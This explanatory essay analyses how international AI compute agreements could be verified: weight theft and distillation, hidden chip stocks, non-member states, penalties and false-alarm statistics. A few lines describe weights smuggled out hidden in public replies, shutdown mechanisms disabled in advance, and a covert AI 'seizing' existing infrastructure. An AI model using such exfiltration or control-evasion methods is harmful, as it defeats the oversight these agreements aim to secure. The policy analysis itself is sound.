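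*Introducing Plan A* describes a scenario in which millions to billions of AIs are at the level of top human experts by the mid-2030s. Many of them work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. The AI Futures Project accepts that solving alignment would probably improve algorithms as a side effect. The low historical rate of breakthroughs is therefore a poor guide to that decade, unless regulators can keep these AIs away from the dangerous topics.

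### Stolen and published models

A covert project could save years by stealing a model. The final training run may take only weeks, but the developer has spent much longer on the experiments that made it possible, and the thief benefits from those experiments without having to run them. The thief copies the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and even a trillion of them fit on an ordinary hard drive.

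States already have reasons to steal from AI companies. Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, was not generally available when Lohn said China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. China might also want algorithms or practical knowledge of how to train models. Kokotajlo says he would assume that Chinese intelligence has deeply penetrated all the American AI companies, although little about this is public.

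A covert project could copy a model's abilities without stealing the model, because distillation needs only the model's outputs, which the project could collect through ordinary customer accounts. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the Chinese military published over three years. They show the military buying models that developers had trained on American compute or distilled from American models. The AI Futures Project has proposed countermeasures, but its list of open problems includes better limits on what a cheater could gain through distillation.

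In the scenario, the two countries pause until they are confident they can prevent the theft of model weights, and they resume scaling in January 2030. The team says this date could slip without ruining the plan, but the countries eventually have to agree on whether theft is possible. *Introducing Plan A* describes data centers with so little outgoing bandwidth that sending a model's weights over the network would take decades. For the transfer of a one-terabyte model to take 20 years, the connection could carry only about 1,600 bytes, or a few hundred words, per second. A data center that serves the public sends out far more text than that, so its operators would also have to check that nobody was hiding pieces of the model in the replies.

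Such protections cannot cover models that anyone can download. The plan would ban new open releases of advanced models, but existing copies would remain. One reader of the scenario worried that newly published techniques could make those old models dangerous. A cheater might then not need a large training run, only enough chips to run and adjust a model it already had.

If a covert project caught up with the legal ones by stealing a model, its shortage of chips would still slow further progress. The theft would help more the closer the legal models were to superintelligence. A theft in 2029 might save the project a year or two of catching up, while one in the mid-2030s could immediately give it AI that does research at an expert level.

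### How long a level of coverage stays adequate

The compute that a dangerous project needs will fall over time, but estimates of how fast vary widely and measure different things. A footnote in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) cites Epoch AI for the finding that the price customers pay for a given ability falls about 50-fold a year. That price is for using finished models, and it also reflects cheaper chips and competition between sellers, so it probably overstates how fast the compute needed for training falls. At the low end, the AI Futures Project imagines an isolated project with 100,000 chips improving its algorithms 10- to 100-fold between 2030 and 2040, which is 1.3- to 1.6-fold a year.

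An example with illustrative inputs, including a rate between these two, shows the effect on coverage. In it, a violation that matters needs 5 million H100e today, that requirement falls threefold a year, and the world's stock stays at 200 million H100e.

| Years from now | H100e a violation needs | Chip coverage needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 million | 97.5% |
| 1 | 1.7 million | 99.2% |
| 2 | 560,000 | 99.7% |
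| 3 | 185,000 | 99.9% |

The AI Futures Project expects investigators to reach 98.5% coverage, which would leave 3 million H100e unaccounted for in this example. That coverage would be adequate for less than six months. After three years, coverage would be adequate only if no more than 185,000 H100e were unaccounted for.

The world's stock of AI chips will probably keep growing. The AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast* predicted in 2025 that it would grow 2.25-fold a year and reach 100 million H100e by December 2027. At that rate, a stock of 200 million would pass 2 billion in three years, and inspectors would need to cover 99.99% of it. But if they registered every new chip, they could still miss the same 185,000 H100e and meet that requirement.

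It is therefore more useful to ask how long a particular hidden stock stays too small. If a violation needs Q chips today, the cheater has H, and the need falls by a factor of f each year, the time in years is

T = ln(Q/H) / ln(f).

The next table keeps Q at 5 million.

| Hidden stock (H100e) | Need falls 10-fold a decade | Need falls 100-fold a decade | Need falls 3-fold a year | Need falls 10-fold a year |
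|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 5.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.1 years | 6 months |
| 500,000 | 10 years | 5 years | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| 100,000 | 17 years | 8.5 years | 3.6 years | 1.7 years |

These are the times until the cheater has enough chips to begin a dangerous project. The project itself would take more time, during which inspectors could still find it. Theft or a breakthrough could also suddenly reduce the number of chips needed, which the formula doesn't allow for.

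Better coverage would delay a hidden project, but longer delays require finding a larger share of its chips. If the computing power the project needs falls threefold each year, finding half of a hidden stock of 500,000 H100e would delay it by less than eight months. Halving the pace of algorithmic progress, which the plan's critic thinks is the most regulators could manage, would delay it by about two years. To achieve the same delay through inspections alone, the verifier would have to find 90% of the hidden chips.

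## Which agreements can tolerate gaps

Whether a slow covert project makes an agreement unsafe depends on what the parties promised. The table compares four kinds of agreement in a world with 200 million H100e. In each row a cheater hides 500,000 of them, so chip coverage is 99.75%.

| Agreement | Violation that matters | What 500,000 hidden H100e could do | How the agreement loses value |
|---|---|---|---|
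| Advance notice of large training runs | A large run that nobody declared | Finish a secret run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 58 days | Gradually, with each run the verifier misses |
| Shared slowdown | Enough extra research to build a useful lead | Speed up a lab with 15 million H100e by about 2.6% | Gradually, as the lead grows |
| Cap on capability | An AI above the agreed level | Pass the cap after some years | Suddenly, once someone passes the cap |
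| Complete halt | Any project that can keep advancing | Reach superintelligence in about 14 years, or sooner with better algorithms | Suddenly, and with fewer chips as algorithms improve |

Daley's test case is an advance-notice agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set size, while both continued developing AI. If one of them made ten large runs a year and hid one, the other would still hear about nine. The loss would be only one-tenth if all runs mattered equally, but a government will hide the run it most wants to keep secret. Daley also points out that if inspectors find a run after the developer has trained and copied the model, the information comes too late to serve as a warning. Still, the deceived country has kept its own AI program going, so it has lost some warning time but has not fallen behind.

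Under a slowdown, a cheater gains ground gradually. The AI Futures Project estimates that progress is six times slower with ten times less compute. At that rate, a lab that secretly added 500,000 H100e to its 15 million would gain about nine days a year. A company that used 26% of its compute for research under a 20% limit would progress about 23% faster. Its lead would be almost three months after the first year and eleven months after the fourth, so its rivals would have time to notice that its products were improving too quickly.

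Under a cap, by contrast, hidden research below the limit does little harm. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty of this general type, with strict oversight above a compute threshold. A network of national AI safety institutes would audit models, security and management, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. A secret project would defeat the treaty's purpose if it produced an AI that the auditors would have stopped. Better algorithms could let it do so with a training run below the threshold, so even finding every chip would not prevent this.

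An agreement can also tolerate gaps more easily if it sets a higher cap on AI capabilities. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, legal AI stops at the level of top human experts. A cheater has to catch up with the legal labs before it can pass them, and if someone discovers the cheating, governments can let those labs resume development with far more chips than the cheater has.

A complete halt is the least able to tolerate gaps because everyone else has stopped, so even a slow project eventually takes the lead. A two-year halt could probably tolerate 500,000 hidden chips, but a twenty-year halt could not. Verification also becomes less effective over time, because growing compute shortens the 12 months that a cheater in Gan's example needs to overtake the leader. A year into the pause, the cheater needs only 8.6 months, so inspectors who take ten months to discover a violation would be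 fast enough at the start but too slow by then.

The two countries in Gan's example would pay for enough monitoring until month 18.9 of the 36-month pause. If monitoring cost half as much, they would pay until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, they would never agree to it. If the country that was ahead observed the whole pause while its rival cheated from the first day, the rival would overtake it, but the original leader would still be first to reach AI better than the best human experts. The violation would be decisive only if the rival could do something important with its temporary lead.

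### 100,000 hidden chips in two different worlds

The plan in the AI Futures Project scenario lets companies keep building data centers. In July 2026, a reader proposed a harsher alternative in which governments would destroy a large share of existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories need. If the deal later collapsed, the reader expected that rebuilding the industry and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to revive the agreement.

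A team member replied that this could be as good as their plan or better, but that it might make a covert project more dangerous. If legal AI keeps advancing, 100,000 hidden chips would give little strategic advantage, because they would be one two-thousandth of the world's stock in 2029 and a shrinking share after that. But in a world that had dismantled its chip industry, they might be the largest AI cluster anywhere.

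The team member imagined such a world in 2040, with talks about restarting AI stalled. In this scenario, a covert project has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient since 2030 and is a few years from automating AI research. With a 100-fold gain, its 100,000 chips would do the work of 10 million in 2030. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that while legal projects are making progress, governments can adjust their speed to stay ahead of a possible cheater, but they can't go as fast as possible because the cheater is probably stealing much of their progress.

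The reader was less worried. Governments frightened enough to blow up their own chip factories might not want a covert project, and the reader couldn't see who else could hide 100,000 chips. The reader also put the chance that spies would uncover such a project above 70%, and expected other countries to bomb it. Even a successful project would be easier to notice, because its AI would have to build robots and data centers instead of seizing existing ones.

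Another commenter objected that fear doesn't remove the incentive to cheat. Countries that thought AI was very dangerous would agree on a lower limit, but each could still gain power by secretly exceeding it. The reader answered that countries sometimes keep their word even when they would gain by breaking it.

A 70% chance of discovery would deter a calculating government unless success was worth more than 2.3 times what it would lose by getting caught. A government that tried anyway would have a 30% chance of escaping discovery. The team member's argument is about who reaches dangerous AI first, while the reader's is about what its owner could do with it, so both could be right. Dismantling the industry would also mean that the chip registry had no new chips to lose track of, but it would make each chip that investigators had already missed more valuable to a cheater. The team member didn't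 think it was obvious which effect would be larger.

### States that stay outside

Even perfect monitoring of an agreement's members can miss a country that never signed. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

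Non-members matter less when an agreement requires less of its members. If Washington and Beijing agreed only to notify each other of large training runs, a run in a third country might surprise them, but they could still rely on each other's notices. Under a slowdown, outsiders gain ground steadily. If members moved at half speed, an outsider two years behind and moving at full speed would catch up in four years, compared with two under a halt. Both figures may be too short, because followers make much of their progress by copying the leader. In Gan's example, a country six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's work. That help runs out as the country closes the gap, so catching a leader that has stopped takes twice as long as the original lag.

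Outsiders also need chips. MIRI proposes that members stop exporting AI chips and chipmaking equipment to states that stay out. Under its plan, states that join would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while holdouts would face sanctions and visa bans. Because so few companies make advanced chips, members could slow an outsider's growth considerably, though the American controls show that smugglers can still deliver hundreds of thousands of chips.

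Controlling new chips doesn't remove the ones an outsider already has. According to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, which the research organisation Forethought published as a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, countries other than the United States and China would hold 12% of the world's compute when the deal began. With a world stock of 200 million H100e, that is 24 million. If a tenth failed each year and nobody replaced them, 14 million would still work after five years. They would belong to many governments and companies, so no single project could easily use them all.

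In the AI Futures Project's scenario, those countries' share of the world's compute grows to 45% by 2040. If they had stayed outside and members had still sold them the chips, the agreement's coverage of compute would have fallen from 88% to 55%, even if inspectors never lost track of a chip.

Members could also use outsiders to cheat. A government could rent chips in a non-member state, as Chinese companies did under the American controls, or spread one training run across several countries. Daley therefore treats a two-country agreement as a simplification. A working system would need help from other states that host chips and cloud services.

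### What happens after someone is caught

An agreement can work with a lower chance of detection if its penalties are heavier or more certain. Daley wants the parties to settle in advance what counts as a serious breach and how they will respond. They could start with extra inspections and later suspend access to each other's markets. Under MIRI's proposal, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions but could eventually act to disrupt a dangerous project.

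The simplest response to cheating is to suspend the agreement and start developing AI again. In Gan's example this threat is credible, because the betrayed country would recover a share of strategic control worth 1.2, while the extra costs and risk would come to 0.8. If control were worth half as much, restarting would bring only 0.6, less than the added costs and risk, and a cheater could expect the other country to stay paused. Suspension also suits a slowdown better than a halt, because parties that agreed to a halt for fear of a race would have to start one to punish cheating.

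#### Destroying the new data centers

The AI Futures Project's plan includes a much harsher response, called mutually assured compute destruction. Each country's new chips would work only while they kept receiving codes from its rival. Each country would also build its new data centers within the rival's reach, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal failed, each side could disable or destroy what the other had built since signing.

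A country might abandon the deal as well as cheat on it. Companies keep adding chips while the deal holds, so a country that later abandoned it could move much faster than before. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a lab one year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away by 2033. Forethought estimates the speedup at 25-fold by 2033 and about 600-fold by 2040, so a year of progress would take about 15 days in 2033 and less than 15 hours in 2040.

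Those speeds leave very little time to respond. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses the danger that a state will suddenly break an agreement that relies only on verification. If the other parties can check compliance almost in real time, the cheater has to finish its decisive move very quickly, perhaps within hours. That would be reassuring in 2033, but Forethought's figures suggest that hours could be enough by 2040. A cheater might also copy its model to another site before the data center was destroyed, or disable the shutdown mechanism in advance.

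Forethought worries most that nobody would carry out the threat to destroy a cheater's data centers. Under nuclear deterrence, the expectation of retaliation stops a country from attacking, but here it would stop the victim from punishing the cheater, because the victim would lose its own data centers in return. The victim might also have to destroy chip factories and robots to prevent quick rebuilding, and by then they could make up most of the economy.

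China would have another reason to hesitate. Each country would keep as many chips in protected storage as it had before the deal, and in 2029 the United States would have far more. Forethought calculates that destroying all other chips in 2040 would reduce China's compute from about half of America's to a tenth.

Kokotajlo wants the response to be expensive so that governments don't use it over a tariff dispute. They would destroy the data centers only to stop something they feared more. He concedes that if a president announced a push to build superintelligence and the risk seemed fairly low, other countries might do nothing. He thinks this would still be better than the current race, because they would have had years to study the danger.

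A penalty deters much less if a potential cheater doubts that it will be imposed. If a penalty of nine times the gain is sure to follow detection, a 10% chance of detection is enough to cancel the expected gain from cheating. If the other parties would impose the penalty only one time in five, the chance of detection has to reach 50%. If they would impose it only one time in ten, even certain detection only makes the cheater break even.

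A critic of the AI Futures Project plan objected that radar can detect missiles in flight, whereas the sign of a dangerous AI project might be a disagreement among experts. A country could also destroy its rival's chips for unrelated reasons, such as its own economy depending on chips less than the rival's did. The critic wanted rules for settling disputes before either side resorted to destroying chips. The team replied that it had deliberately left the rules loose and would welcome a better design, but that openness combined with the threat of destruction was already better than no deal.

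Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb data centers automatically when they detect a violation. Automation would make the threat more believable, but it would also make mistakes more dangerous. A 1% chance of a false alarm each year would mean almost a 10% chance of accidentally destroying a large part of the economy within a decade. Placing the data centers abroad is meant to reduce the risk of war, since an attack on Mongolia is less likely to start one than an attack on Virginia, though Kokotajlo accepts that an attack abroad could still start one.

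The threat also doesn't apply to hidden chips, where this kind of agreement most needs help. Codes and foreign sites give a rival power only over declared chips. Destroying those can punish a government for a covert project, but the hidden cluster keeps running until somebody finds it.

### How much a clean record proves

Most years, inspectors will probably report no violation. To see how far that should reassure a government once false alarms are counted, take the same 20% initial chance of cheating as before and a 5% chance of a false alarm against a country that complies. If c is the initial chance of cheating, d the chance of detection and f the chance of a false alarm, the chance of cheating after a year without an alarm is

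c × (1 − d) / [c × (1 − d) + (1 − c) × (1 − f)].

With a 40% chance of detection, 120 of the 200 cheaters in 1,000 such cases would go undetected. Of the 800 countries that complied, 760 would trigger no alarm. So 120 of the 880 clean records, or 13.6%, would belong to cheaters.

| Chance of detecting a cheater | Chance of cheating after no alarm | Chance of cheating after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
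| 10% | 19.1% | 33% |
| 40% | 13.6% | 67% |
| 80% | 5.0% | 80% |
| 95% | 1.3% | 83% |

Better detection makes a clean record much more reassuring, but it does less to make alarms reliable. Even at 80% detection, one alarm in five would be false. If the initial chance of cheating were only 2%, about three alarms in four would be false, and a government that imposed penalties after every alarm would mostly punish countries that had complied. Baker and colleagues rated verification methods on both detection and false alarms because a method that misses few cheaters can still be unusable if it produces too many false alarms.

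Critics say that partial verification makes governments too confident when inspectors find nothing. The usual reply is that incomplete checks are dangerous only when people hide the checks' limits. The arithmetic partly supports this reply. If a government knows that the system catches only 40% of cheaters, a clean record should lower its estimate of the risk of cheating from 20% to 13.6%. If officials told it that the system caught 80%, it would put the risk at 5%, when the true risk was almost three times as high.

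The reply assumes that governments know the limits of verification and admit them. Nobody has measured the detection rate for a covert AI project, and a leader who wants a treaty approved has a reason to prefer a higher estimate. A careful rival is also harder to catch than average, so an average detection rate overstates how strongly its clean record indicates compliance.

Whether a government can safely accept a 13.6% risk depends on the agreement. Under an advance-notice agreement, it can keep developing AI and spying, so a mistake would only reduce its warning time. Under a long halt, the same mistake could leave it with no AI program of its own when a secret one succeeds. Even the 5% risk that remains with 80% detection might be too high for a halt.

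### Why better monitoring can lead to demands for more

Governments could respond to the remaining risk by asking for closer inspections, but Daley warns that this can make an agreement harder to reach. An inspected country that fears spying limits what it will show, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand more access, and the inspected country then worries even more about spying.

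Better AI tools could speed up this cycle by extracting more secrets from the same records. A series of reports on chip use might show how often a lab runs experiments, and a pattern of breakdowns might show how reliable a country's computing is. The inspected country has to consider what future software could extract from data its rival has stored.

Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which describes how politicians used real technical doubts in the debate over a test ban. A country could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of the ban assumed this would be easy and called any chance of it unacceptable, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to do in secret. Neither side's standard followed from the science. Opponents of an AI agreement could similarly present every imaginable way to hide a cluster as proof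 that no agreement can work. Some of these objections will reveal real flaws, but others will be meant to kill the agreement.

Insisting on near-complete coverage before signing is a problem because opponents can always raise the required percentage if it isn't tied to the size of a dangerous project. A standard based on how much hidden compute would matter, and how soon inspectors must find it, is harder to change. But Daley expects politicians to argue about those numbers too, and better algorithms would give them good reasons to revise the numbers.

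Daley proposes that the two countries test monitoring equipment together before they settle their negotiating positions. The tests would measure what the equipment can detect, how quickly it can detect it, and what secrets it reveals. Both sides would agree beforehand on the kinds of cheating to try. Experts they both trusted would then publish how much uncertainty remained, but keep the evasion methods secret. The inspected country could also check what data the monitors had collected and kept.

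A group of scientists did similar work for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it took two decades. Daley wants much shorter rounds of testing for AI, which could begin unofficially. These rounds would slow the cycle of suspicion without ending it, because inspection rules cannot control what intelligence agencies work out from other sources.
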